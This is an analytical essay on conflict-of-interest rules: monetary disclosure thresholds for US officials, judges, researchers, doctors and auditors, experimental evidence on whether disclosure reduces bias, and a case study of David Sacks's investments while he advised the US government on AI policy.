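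| Whom the rule covers | Threshold | Measure of size | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal judges | Any shares, "however small" | None | The judge must step aside |
| US agency officials | $15,000 of listed shares in the companies directly involved (set in 2002) | Absolute amount, for the whole household | The official must step aside, sell or get a waiver |
| Researchers with US public health funding | $5,000 in pay and listed shares from one company | Absolute amount | The researcher tells the university, which decides what to do |
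| Drug and device companies that pay US doctors | $13.82 a payment or $138.13 a year (2026) | Absolute amount | The company must report the payment |
| Auditors under the international ethics code | 15 percent of the firm's fees, two years running | Client importance | Another accountant reviews the audit |
| Auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers in the EU | Non-audit fees worth 70 percent of the average audit fee | Ratio of one fee to the other | The auditor can't sell the client more services |

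### Officials and judges

US law generally bars agency officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but it lets the Office of Government Ethics exempt remote or inconsequential interests. The office's *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the exemption limit for shares in a company directly involved in a matter from $5,000 to $15,000. It set the limit at $25,000 for shares in companies that are affected but not directly involved, and at $50,000 for funds that invest in a single industry.

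The office cited no research on whether officials with $15,000 at stake are less biased than officials with more. It defended the $50,000 limit as reasonable and consistent with an existing exemption. Some commenters wanted no limit on single-industry funds, but the office replied that it would have difficulty calling every such holding inconsequential.

One of its examples is a member of an FDA advisory committee who owns $20,000 of shares in the maker of the only similar drug on the market. She may take part, although approval would reduce that company's sales. The exemption wouldn't cover $20,000 of shares in the applicant. Yet she could have more at stake in the exempt holding. If approval raised the applicant's share price by 2 percent and cut the rival's by 5 percent, she would gain $400 on shares in the applicant or lose $1,000 on shares in the rival. Votes on real FDA committees give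 the office's rule some support, since members with ties to competitors were, if anything, slightly more favourable to the drug.

Federal judges once had a looser standard than officials do now. Until 1974, they had to step aside only if they had a "substantial interest" in a case. A Senate committee's report, filed with the Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 1064* (1974), describes arguments over whether 100 of a company's million shares were substantial, whether $1,000 was substantial to a judge with $100,000 invested, and whether the answer depended on the company's own finances. Each judge had to decide alone, and critics could later attack the decision in hindsight.

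Congress ended these arguments by dropping the test of size. Title 28 of the U.S. Code now defines a financial interest as ownership "however small," and the two sides in a case can't agree to overlook it. The senators wanted certainty and public confidence in the courts. They also cited Supreme Court decisions suggesting that even a fairly small direct interest could make a hearing unfair, but no research on whether small holdings sway judges.

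A strict rule was practical for judges because they are easy to replace. The committee counted about 667 federal judges and noted that chief judges could assign a substitute. An agency, by contrast, may have only one or two people who understand a particular technology.

The size of a stake still matters in parts of the judges' law. Shares held through a mutual fund don't count unless the judge helps manage the fund. Under a 1988 amendment, a judge who discovers a holding after spending substantial time on a case may sell it and stay on the case, but only if the outcome could not have substantially affected the holding's value. The judge therefore has to decide what "substantially" means, much as judges did before 1974.

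### Research funding

The threshold for researchers has been both raised and lowered. In 1994 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed that researchers it funds should declare interests above $5,000. Many universities and other commenters called this too low, and HHS's *Objectivity in Research* (1995) doubled it to $10,000. HHS cited the experience of state universities in California, where interests of up to $10,000 had not raised concerns.

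This is the closest any of these rule-makers came to citing evidence for a particular figure, but the evidence is weak. It shows that administrators hadn't seen a problem, but a $9,000 consulting fee could tilt a researcher's interpretation of a trial without anybody at the university noticing. Many commenters had also complained that HHS underestimated the paperwork, and the department raised the threshold partly to reduce it.

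HHS's *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011) went back to a $5,000 threshold. Some commenters wanted to keep $10,000, while many wanted $100 or zero. HHS said $5,000 struck the right balance between the administrative burden and the benefit to objectivity. It acknowledged the limits of the research and described the original rules as "proactive rather than reactive to specific evidence of bias."

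HHS had other reasons to act. Newspapers had reported allegations of bias among researchers it funded, members of Congress had demanded stronger oversight, and its inspector general had found weaknesses in how universities handled conflicts. Industry ties had also become more common, rising from 28 percent of academic researchers in a 1996 survey to 52.8 percent in 2007. These are good reasons to tighten the rules, but they don't explain why the threshold should be $5,000 rather than $2,000 or $8,000.

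For a company listed on a stock exchange, the version in force in August 2026, the eCFR's *Responsible Prospective Contractors*, adds together the company's payments to a researcher over the past year and the value of the researcher's shares in it. If the company is unlisted, any shares must be declared. A researcher with $4,900 of shares in a large drug company therefore has nothing to declare, while a colleague with $50 of shares in a start-up does. The difference is sensible because nobody knows what the start-up's shares are worth, and one successful trial could multiply their value but might hardly move the large company's share price.

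When a researcher's financial interest exceeds the threshold, the university decides whether it could directly and significantly affect the research. If so, the university can appoint an independent monitor, for example, or require the researcher to sell the shares. Because the researcher can often stay on the project, a low threshold is less disruptive than it would be if everyone above it had to step aside.

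Different thresholds can apply to the same person. The FDA, which is part of HHS, used a $25,000 threshold for certain payments from companies to the researchers who run their trials. Some commenters asked HHS to make the thresholds match, but it replied that this was not feasible because the rules could differ in nature, scope and applicability.

### Lunches and audit fees

Open Payments, the database behind much of the research on prescribing, has by far the lowest dollar threshold. According to the *Data Collection* page from CMS, the agency that runs the database, a company can leave out a payment of less than $13.82 in 2026 unless its payments to that doctor exceed $138.13 over the year. A sales representative could therefore bring a doctor ten $13.50 lunches without the company having to report any of them. An eleventh would bring the total to $148.50, and the company would have to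 report all eleven. If repeated contact matters more than the value of the food, omitting the first ten lunches leaves a significant gap in the data.

These minimums rise with consumer prices, which is unusual. The smaller one was $10.49 in 2018. In 1995, HHS didn't adopt a suggestion to adjust its research threshold for inflation, so inflation makes that threshold stricter each year. If prices have risen as much as the Open Payments minimum since 2018, $5,000 in 2026 buys what about $3,800 bought in 2018.

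The rules for auditors use relative measures. The international ethics code for accountants requires an accountant from outside the firm to review the audit when a client of wide public interest, such as a listed company, provides more than 15 percent of the firm's fees for two years in a row. If this continues for five years, the firm normally has to give up the client. The concern is that a firm may be afraid to lose such a large client.

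The EU caps the non-audit services that an auditor can sell to a client, because lawmakers worried that this work could compromise the auditor's independence. But the cap rises with the audit fee, so it doesn't limit the auditor's total stake. A company that pays €1 million a year for its audit can buy up to €700,000 of other services, while one that pays €2 million can buy up to €1.4 million.

Enron would have passed the first test and failed the second. Its fees were about 1 percent of Arthur Andersen's revenue, far below the 15 percent limit, but it paid about as much for non-audit work as for its audit, well above the 70 percent cap. Research on audits doesn't show which test is better, because hardly any researchers have looked for a fee level at which auditors become lenient.

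### Research on the size of researchers' interests

Graham, Karnes and colleagues, in *Evidence for stratified conflicts of interest policies in research contexts* (2022), asked whether medical research could justify the distinctions these policies draw. They collected 167 studies, published from 1986 to 2021, that examined whether industry funding or authors' financial interests were associated with problems in drug and device trials. The problems included poor methods, results that favoured the sponsor, and conclusions that didn't match the results.

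None of the 167 studies tested whether the amount mattered. Nearly all examined industry funding, and 33 examined authors' interests separately, but they mostly recorded only whether an interest existed. In ten studies of funding and four of authors' interests, researchers collected information on different kinds of ties but reduced it to a yes or no before the analysis.

Only a few studies compared types of interest. In one, which covered 542 psychiatry studies, 78 percent of those sponsored by the drug's maker had positive results, compared with 48 percent of those with no drug-company sponsor and 28 percent of those sponsored by a competitor. Two other comparisons of this kind found no significant difference. The most consistent finding was that trials with an industry-employed author were more likely to have favourable results.

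Most policies treat interests differently according to their type or amount, but the distinctions vary from policy to policy. The British Medical Association's guidance, for example, requires people to declare gifts above £500, but shares only above £25,000 or 1 percent of the company. Graham and colleagues also note that policies tend to have strict rules on meals and travel for individuals but few on industry grants to their universities, which can be worth far more.

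The review left out studies of prescribing, treatment guidelines and regulatory decisions, so it doesn't show that nobody has studied the size of a stake. The studies of blood thinners and Indian credit ratings both examined it. Graham and colleagues also knew of some studies of amounts in medical research that fell outside their search because they looked only at totals or at other outcomes. The gap they found is in the evidence on whether larger payments make clinical trials more biased, which is the question that matters for setting the HHS threshold.

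Later research doesn't seem to have filled this gap. Hilda Bastian, who sits on two Australian committees that advise on conflicts of interest, looked for newer evidence and concluded that the 2022 review was still the best available (*There's Still Too Much Uncertainty About Conflict of Interest Bias*, Absolutely Maybe). Her search was informal, so she may have missed something. She also mentions a 2024 paper by Graham and others, but it argues for studying industry's influence on research as a whole rather than on individuals, and doesn't measure the effect of different amounts of money.

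Graham and colleagues recommend stricter rules that treat all interests alike until research shows that some are less risky. This would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants an exemption. But treating a $20 lunch like a $500,000 shareholding also requires an assumption about risk, and the studies in the review support that assumption no better than they support a $5,000 threshold.

### How much bias can a threshold miss?

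Suppose 1,000 people review products for a government agency. Of these, 900 have ties worth $100 each to the companies involved, and 100 have ties worth $50,000 each. The agency examines only ties above $5,000.

If a small tie causes two points of bias and a large one causes four, the small ties cause 1,800 points in total and the large ones 400, so the threshold covers about 18 percent of the bias. If bias is instead proportional to dollars, each large tie causes 500 times as much bias as a small one. The large ties total $5 million and the small ones $90,000, so the same threshold covers about 98 percent of the bias.

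The evidence on doctors looks more like the first case. In the blood-thinner study, food worth about $30 raised prescribing by 5 percent and a fee of about $3,000 raised it by 6 percent. If 900 doctors received the food and 100 received the fee, a threshold between the two amounts would cover only about 12 percent of the combined effect. The study of Indian credit ratings is closer to the second case, because bias grew with the amount paid, though not necessarily in proportion.

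A threshold can still be useful in the first case. If the agency has time to examine only 100 people, it should choose those with large ties, because it could then deal with up to 400 points of bias instead of 200. The threshold misses most of the bias because small ties are so common, even though each large tie involves more bias.

Whether the agency should also examine the small ties depends on how much it costs to remove each point of bias. Suppose each examination costs $300 and removes all of the person's bias. In the first case, examining the small ties costs $150 per point, twice as much as for the large ones. If the total is still 2,200 points but bias is proportional to dollars, each small tie causes only about 0.04 points, and removing a point costs nearly $7,000. An agency might reasonably pay $150 but not $7,000, so it can't choose a sensible threshold without some idea of how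 bias grows with the size of the tie.

### Reasons to keep a threshold anyway

Rule-makers can't wait for that evidence, and a threshold has advantages that don't depend on it, such as reducing administrative work. Even a system that leaves out the smallest payments can produce an overwhelming number of records. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* (2026) reports 17.07 million for a single year, covering 667,898 doctors and 362,261 other practitioners. Researchers can analyse that many records by computer, but an ethics officer who has to read each declaration and decide what to do about it would have to ignore most of them.

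This is also the best argument that a threshold can reduce bias. An officer with 1,000 trivial declarations to process may spend only two minutes on a $50,000 consulting contract, the same as on each trivial item. HHS made a similar point in 1995, explaining that researchers should consider a broad range of interests but declare only the relevant ones, so that universities would have to manage even fewer.

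Privacy is another reason to set a threshold, because a rule with no minimum requires people to reveal every small investment, often including those of a spouse and children. But a threshold can also intrude on privacy, because somebody has to check whether a holding exceeds it. One commenter told the Office of Government Ethics that raising its limit to $15,000 would lead to more questions about the exact value of people's shares. The office replied that the change wouldn't affect what officials had to report, which didn't address the concern about follow-up questions.

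Strict rules can also drive away experts. If more than half of academic researchers have industry ties, an agency that excluded all of them would have far fewer experts to choose from, and those left might know less about the newest products. Some commenters on HHS's 2010 proposal worried that tighter rules would discourage useful work with companies. These concerns weigh more heavily against recusal than against disclosure, so a rule can reasonably set a much lower threshold for disclosure.

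Finally, a fixed figure is clear. Officials can compare their shares with $15,000, whereas judges under the old law had to guess what "substantial" meant. But people can deliberately stay just below a published figure, as some federal employees apparently did with their salaries to avoid restrictions on future jobs. The rule for officials makes this harder by adding together a household's shares in the same company. A company can still offer an adviser $4,900 because $5,100 would have to be reported.

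These arguments justify ignoring some interests, but they don't show that those interests are harmless. An ethics office can reasonably exempt $15,000 of shares because it has limited staff and needs specialists. But if it also calls the shares "inconsequential," it is predicting that they won't affect how officials behave, and the experiments with gifts worth less than a euro are a reason to doubt that prediction.

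## Does disclosing a stake reduce the bias it causes?

Most money thresholds determine who has to disclose an interest, and often nothing more happens after that. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure might reduce bias by making advisers more careful or by warning their audience to discount what they say. It might also discourage people from accepting the money. Experiments provide little evidence that advisers restrain themselves or that audiences correct for the bias. There is better evidence that publicity deters people from taking money, though mainly small amounts.

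### Coins in a jar

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain describes an experiment he published with Loewenstein and Moore in 2005. They assigned each of 147 students to be an adviser or an estimator. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in each of six jars and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. They saw each jar for only about ten seconds, from three feet away. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator.

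Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately. Others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. In one of the two groups with this conflict, the estimator could read how the adviser earned money in a large-type note under the suggestion. Advisers also wrote down a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The difference between this estimate and their suggestion showed how much they were exaggerating.

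| Average per jar | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

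Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, but the gap between those suggestions and the estimators' guesses widened by only about $2.50. The estimators therefore made larger errors with disclosure than without it. They also earned less and their advisers earned more, although both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

Cain offers two explanations for the extra exaggeration. Advisers who expect their audience to discount a suggestion may inflate it to compensate. They may also feel entitled to exaggerate because the audience has had fair warning, which Cain calls moral licensing. In the model of the consultant who shades her scores, such a warning would reduce the fixed discomfort of feeling dishonest, so she would start shading at a lower rate of pay. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, report further experiments on both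 mechanisms.

The coin jars were a flawed test because almost everybody underestimated them. The average guess after disclosure almost exactly matched the average jar's value of $18.16, and the errors came from guessing too high on some jars and too low on others. A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four local houses, which participants could judge better. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a conflict suggested $236,137 if they kept it secret and $255,394 if they had to write out a disclosure by hand. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly this time, but advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose, as they had with the jars.

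Even a blunt warning may not protect people from a misleading number. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50 percent too high or too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

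### Pressure to comply

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain asked members of the public in Pittsburgh to choose between two lotteries with small prizes. One was so much better that 98 percent of people had preferred it in a pilot test. Some advisers could win a prize only if the person they advised chose the worse lottery, and most of these advisers recommended it.

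The share of choosers who took the worse lottery rose from 42 percent when these advisers kept quiet about their interest to 76 percent when they disclosed it. Choosers who received a disclosure tended to trust the advice less, but they felt more uncomfortable turning it down and more pressure to help the adviser, apparently because they saw the disclosure as a request for a favour.

The prizes were small, so choosers may not have minded losing a little to please a stranger. Sah and her colleagues repeated the experiment with prizes worth more than twice as much, including a $50 voucher. Without disclosure, fewer people took the worse lottery (30 percent), but with disclosure 75 percent still did.

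In later experiments in the series, choosers felt less pressure when they could decide in private or change their minds afterwards. When the experimenters told them privately about the adviser's interest, 53 percent took the worse lottery, compared with 75 percent when the adviser told them. But in the first experiment, 42 percent took it without any disclosure, so these results don't show that a warning from a third party is better than no disclosure.

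In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) found that people also worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation. This is a serious problem for a patient sitting opposite a doctor. It should matter less to a minister reading a committee's report, who can ignore the advice without facing the people who gave it.

Disclosing a stake can make an audience more trusting. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found that people took a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise, which made the blogger more persuasive. The effect weakened when people thought carefully about the disclosure.

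### Experiments in which disclosure helped

Disclosure has reduced bias in other experiments, three of which Cain and Banker (2020) describe in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Koch and Schmidt found this effect when the audience received feedback and advisers could build a reputation, Church and Kuang when the audience could punish bad advice, and Sah when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first.

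Cain and Banker object that bad advice in these experiments was often an obvious lie. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, and many advisers suggested a number outside it, which the feedback exposed. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an adviser who had given bad advice was certain to pay a penalty if the investor asked for one. But a doctor who prescribes a sponsor's painkiller too freely usually has a plausible medical reason, so a patient can't tell whether the money influenced the prescription.

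Cain ran the earlier experiments being defended here, and guessing the value of a coin jar isn't much like practising medicine either. But the objection fits the evidence on stock analysts, whose conflicts did not distort the forecasts that would soon be checked against results. Disclosure seems to help most when the audience can check the advice, and in those cases the conflict may do little harm anyway. Competition between advisers could also limit the bias. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars to study advisers who cared about their reputations, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

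Experience also affects how people treat conflicted advice, since large investors discounted such advice from analysts and small investors did not. Patients may resemble the small investors. According to Genevieve Kanter, whose research Relias Media describes, publishing drug-company payments made people more sceptical of all doctors, including their own. This general loss of trust doesn't help patients identify biased advice, and it penalises doctors who refused the money.

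### Publishing payments to doctors

Public disclosure could still reduce bias by changing which payments doctors accept. A 2009 Massachusetts law required drug companies to report their payments to doctors. In *Let the Sunshine In*, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) compared doctors in the state's border counties with doctors just across the border. After the law, Massachusetts doctors wrote fewer prescriptions for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics.

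Chao and Larkin's *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (2022) also found that brand-name prescribing fell. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* reports a drop of about 4 percent for doctors at the state's medical schools. Generic prescriptions didn't rise to match, so these doctors seem to have prescribed fewer drugs overall.

Prescribing began to fall before the state released any data, so patients' reactions to the data can't have caused the change. Chao and Larkin suggest that some doctors changed their behaviour to avoid looking biased. Doctors who received the most after the law showed no significant change in prescribing. That group leaves out any doctor whom the law persuaded to give up the meals, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that large payments make doctors immune to publicity.

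Besides requiring disclosure, the Massachusetts law banned gifts, required companies to adopt a code of conduct and set fines of up to $5,000 per violation (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025, *From symbolism to substance*). The gift ban may therefore account for some of the fall in prescribing.

Cheng and colleagues compared four states that had their own disclosure laws with similar states that had none, before and after federal disclosure began. Travel payments in Maryland, which had no such law, fell by 44 percent relative to Massachusetts, and they conclude that the Massachusetts law had already been keeping these payments low. They call the effects of the laws in Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia negligible. But the same calculation for Minnesota gives about 51 percent, with a p-value of 0.06, so the data don't establish that Minnesota's weaker law had less effect than the Massachusetts law.

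### Fewer lunches, larger fees

Publicity seems to discourage small payments more than large ones. *Mandatory Disclosure* (Chen, Levonyan and colleagues, 2019) examined $316 million in payments to 316,622 doctors, which 12 companies had revealed, mostly because of legal settlements. In the three states that made payments public, doctors who accepted less than $100 received less than similar doctors elsewhere, while those who accepted more than $100 received more. Payments for meals and speaking fell, but payments for consulting rose.

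States that collected the same kind of information but kept it confidential looked no different from states with no law. This suggests that doctors were reacting to publicity, and that companies weren't simply avoiding paperwork. Chen and colleagues argue that a doctor who dislikes publicity will want more money to put up with it. Companies would then stop paying doctors who aren't worth the higher price, and pay the others more. But only three states had public disclosure, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

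*The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) studied what happened to drug companies' payments to doctors after the federal government published them online. It covered 50,000 doctors and $100 million in payments for 16 diabetes drugs over 29 months. Average monthly payments didn't change significantly, although they may have risen for more expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed more. Companies and doctors knew beforehand that the data would become public, so those who minded may have changed their behaviour too early for the study to detect.

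The total amount paid to doctors is a poor measure of whether disclosure works. For blood thinners, a $30 meal shifted a doctor's prescribing by nearly the same percentage as a $3,000 fee. Where that holds, a disclosure law that leads companies to stop buying thousands of lunches could reduce bias even if they spend the savings on a few consultants. The same law could have no effect on overall bias if bias grows in proportion to the money.

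### Does it help to disclose the amount?

Disclosing that an adviser received $50,000 gives readers more information than disclosing only that a tie exists, and people do react to the amount. *Healthcare consumers’ perceptions of incentive-linked prescribing*, a 2024 review, found that disclosing a payment might make a doctor seem more honest, but that higher payments reduced patients' trust.

Whether they are right to react this way depends on how bias grows with the amount. A 2026 review of research on painkillers, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, reports that even low-value payments are associated with differences in prescribing, and that these differences often grow with the amount or frequency of payment. The amount is therefore informative, but a small figure can falsely reassure patients, who may stop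 worrying about an $18 lunch that did influence the doctor.

Precise information about a stake doesn't guarantee a good decision. In the lottery experiment, choosers knew exactly what the adviser would gain and which choice would produce it, and most still took the worse lottery. The amount is probably more useful to an ethics officer, who can compare it with the adviser's income, ask who else pays her and take her off the case. A plain statement that the company under review chose and paid the adviser may help the public more than a dollar figure.

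### Limiting sales visits

Some teaching hospitals tried to prevent doctors' ties to drug companies instead of publicising them. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) studied 19 teaching hospitals that restricted visits by drug-company representatives between 2006 and 2012. It used more than 16 million prescriptions to compare 2,126 doctors at these hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors who faced no restrictions of this kind.

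Before the restrictions, a promoted drug had an average market share of 19.3 percent. Relative to the comparison group, the restrictions lowered this by 1.67 percentage points, or about 8.7 percent of the original share. Drugs that representatives didn't promote, nearly all of them generics, gained 0.84 points.

Enforcement seems to have made a large difference. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven hospitals that restricted both gifts and access to the building and had a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the eight other hospitals. People also have to know the rules that cover them. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, a 2026 review, cites interviews with clinical researchers at two Californian universities, fewer than half of whom could describe their institution's policy.

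The 8.7 percent fall is about twice Chao and Larkin's estimate for the Massachusetts law. The comparison is rough because one figure measures market share and the other measures the number of prescriptions, and because the Massachusetts law included a gift ban. The painkiller review is consistent with this difference, since the only study it found of reduced opioid prescribing was about hospital restrictions.

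Restrictions on drug reps' visits can also cut doctors off from useful information. In an editorial quoted in Psychiatric News' *Restrictions on Pharma Detailing Found to Impact Prescribing Patterns* (2017), DeJong and Dudley warned that hospitals should find another way to teach doctors about new drugs. However, Chao and Larkin found that the Massachusetts law affected new drugs less than older ones. If the visits had mainly informed doctors, one would expect a larger effect on new drugs.

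### Disclosure, recusal or divestiture?

Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, argues that policy should shift from revealing conflicts to resolving them. The evidence supports this for judgments that are hard to check. But none of these studies directly compared disclosure with recusal or divestiture, so the choice has to depend partly on how much of the conflict each remedy leaves in place.

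After disclosure, the same adviser still gives the advice and still has the stake. Disclosure can be enough if the audience can easily check or reject the advice. For example, a paid consultant might publish a cost estimate with all her data so an unpaid expert can repeat the calculation. Her client should learn about the payment from someone else and have time to decide in private.

Divestiture keeps the adviser's expertise and removes what she stands to gain. It suits an official who owns shares in a company her office deals with every week, because she could hardly do her job if she stepped aside each time. But she should sell before she sees the evidence. In Gneezy and colleagues' investment experiment, advisers who knew about their commission from the start formed more biased opinions, and selling shares later wouldn't necessarily change an opinion the owner had already formed.

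Some interests can't be sold, such as ten years of past consulting fees or an unspoken hope of a job. Past benefits can still bias a decision, as when the decision makers in Munich favoured producers who had nothing more to give them. Recusal is the safer remedy for these ties when the decision is close, nobody can check it soon, and a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to reverse.

When few people understand a subject, the expertise lost through recusal is harder to replace. An agency that needs a conflicted specialist could let her explain the technology and answer questions, then have people without a stake write the conclusions and vote. Her explanations might still be slanted, so the agency would need at least one other person who knows enough to challenge them.

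## What should the evidence mean for people who advise governments on AI?

Governments need advice on AI from people who understand it, and many of those people own part of the industry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026 while keeping hundreds of investments in technology companies. The White House defended this arrangement in writing, partly by arguing that his stake was small compared with his wealth. Research on stakes and bias gives that argument little support, but it also doesn't show that Sacks's advice was biased.

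### A part-time adviser

Sacks was PayPal's chief operating officer in its early days, according to Fortune (2025), and later co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a group critical of corporate influence on government, credits him with co-writing the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for less regulation and faster permits for data centres. He also pushed to loosen restrictions on selling AI chips abroad, and in December 2025 he helped shape an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Decisions like these can change the value of a whole industry.

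Sacks did this work as a special government employee, a status for outside experts who serve for at most 130 days in any 365. According to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), such experts may keep their private jobs, and a private employer may pay them for time they spend working for the government. Sacks remained a general partner at Craft.

The White House justified Sacks's investments partly on the grounds that his role was temporary. But by the date of the letter, 17 September 2025, the administration was 167 business days old, and nobody had published a count of the days Sacks had worked. Craft said Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit.

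### "Not so substantial"

Federal officials need a waiver or an exemption to take part in a matter that affects their own finances. The statute, as reproduced by NIH, lets the person who appointed them grant a waiver in advance after judging the interest "not so substantial" that it would probably compromise their work. To judge this well, that person would need to know how bias changes with the size of a stake.

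The regulations direct officials to consider factors other than money. The version on the legal website Chan Robles lists the importance of the person's role, how much discretion it involves, how sensitive the matter is and how much the government needs the person. An adviser who helps write national policy has a great deal of discretion, and that should count against a waiver even if the stake is modest.

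Sacks received a waiver for crypto on 5 March 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, cites the White House memo in a letter published by the committee (2025). Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to him. He still held hard-to-sell shares in private crypto companies, which made up less than 3.8 percent of his total investment assets. The White House acknowledged that his work could affect the shares' value, but reasoned that they were too small a part of his assets to affect his integrity.

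The two main holdings were BitGo, which stores cryptocurrency for customers, at about 2.5 percent of Sacks's assets, and Lightning Labs, which develops Bitcoin software, at 1.1 percent. These figures come from *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025), which, like Warren's letter, treats them as shares of Sacks's own assets rather than his firm's.

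A percentage alone is a poor measure of how much money was at stake. Sacks's financial disclosure was confidential, and Warren had to ask the Office of Government Ethics what his investments were worth in total. If they were worth $1 billion, 3.8 percent of them would be worth $38 million, and a 5 percent rise in the value of that portion would earn him $1.9 million. The ordinary exemption for listed shares covers holdings of only up to $15,000.

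The White House's reasoning has some merit, because an extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person. But there is little evidence that a stake stops influencing people when it is a small share of their wealth. Students in Munich were swayed by gifts worth less than a euro, presumably a small part of what they owned. Auditors were, if anything, stricter with clients that provided a larger share of their fees, and legislators' votes followed the percentage in one case and the dollar amount in another. None of these studies measured how a billionaire responds to a few million dollars, so research could neither confirm nor refute the judgment that Sacks's holdings were unlikely to affect his integrity.

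A venture capitalist's stake can also be larger than the value of his own holdings. The partners in a venture fund commonly share about a fifth of the profit it makes for its investors. Suppose an adviser has $10 million of his own money in AI companies and is the only partner in a fund that has invested $500 million of other people's money in them. If a decision raises the companies' value by 5 percent, he gains $500,000 on his own shares and $5 million from his fifth of the fund's $25 million gain. Officials who counted only his own shares when granting a waiver would miss $5 million of his $5.5 million gain.

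### Hundreds of AI investments

A second White House memo, posted in June 2025 and covering AI, indicated that Sacks was selling his stakes in leading AI developers and large cloud companies, such as xAI and Meta, according to Axios (2025). But he and Craft kept many smaller investments. The *New York Times*, as quoted by AlterNet, later counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help directly or indirectly.

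The count of 449 stakes doesn't measure how much money was involved. If each stake were worth $1,000, the total would be $449,000, less than many people have in a single retirement account. Some of the companies may also depend very little on AI policy.

Reviewing an adviser's holdings one by one could hide a large stake. Suppose the adviser owns $25,000 of shares in each of 400 AI companies. A policy that raises their value by 5 percent adds only $1,250 to each holding, which an ethics officer might dismiss, but $500,000 altogether.

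Whether a broad portfolio makes bias more likely depends on the decision. On drug-approval panels, members with ties only to the drug's maker clearly favoured it, while those who also had ties to competitors did not. An adviser who owns shares in hundreds of AI companies may likewise have little reason to favour one over another when the government awards a contract. But a decision to leave the industry unregulated could raise the value of nearly all his shares.

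### The critics and the replies

In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis. She compared them to a presidential pardon in advance, because they permit conduct that would otherwise be a crime. The campaign group Public Citizen demanded Sacks's resignation in *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*.

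Sacks denied that he stood to benefit. He said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments at substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025) reports that his lawyers accused the *Times* of ignoring ethics guidance.

The sales were a real sacrifice, and they removed a large part of his conflict of interest. But someone who loses money by taking a job can still face decisions in which one answer pays him better than another, and which decisions those are depends on what he kept. According to the crypto memo, the ethics office was consulted, but the final decision was the White House's. Warren wrote that it was unclear whether the office had supported that waiver.

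The White House also argued that it needed him. In the crypto memo, White House counsel David Warrington wrote that it would be "exceedingly difficult to find such expertise" if the government excluded technology executives, founders and investors. NBC Los Angeles' *How the White House is handling Elon Musk and potential conflicts* quotes this passage and an official who saw such advisers' outside business interests as the point of the arrangement.

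Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR that he had a bigger problem with Sacks's judgment than with his conflicts of interest. This is the problem of selection again. Someone who believes that AI will transform the economy and that regulation will slow it down has reason both to invest in AI companies and to recommend fewer rules. Sacks might have given the same advice without owning any shares, so the advice itself can't show that his investments biased him, and selling them might not have changed what he recommended.

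### From adviser to council co-chair

Sacks left the adviser post on 26 March 2026, but the Revolving Door Project reports that Trump had named him co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which writes reports and policy recommendations for the president, the day before. The Project's profile of Sacks still listed him in that role in July.

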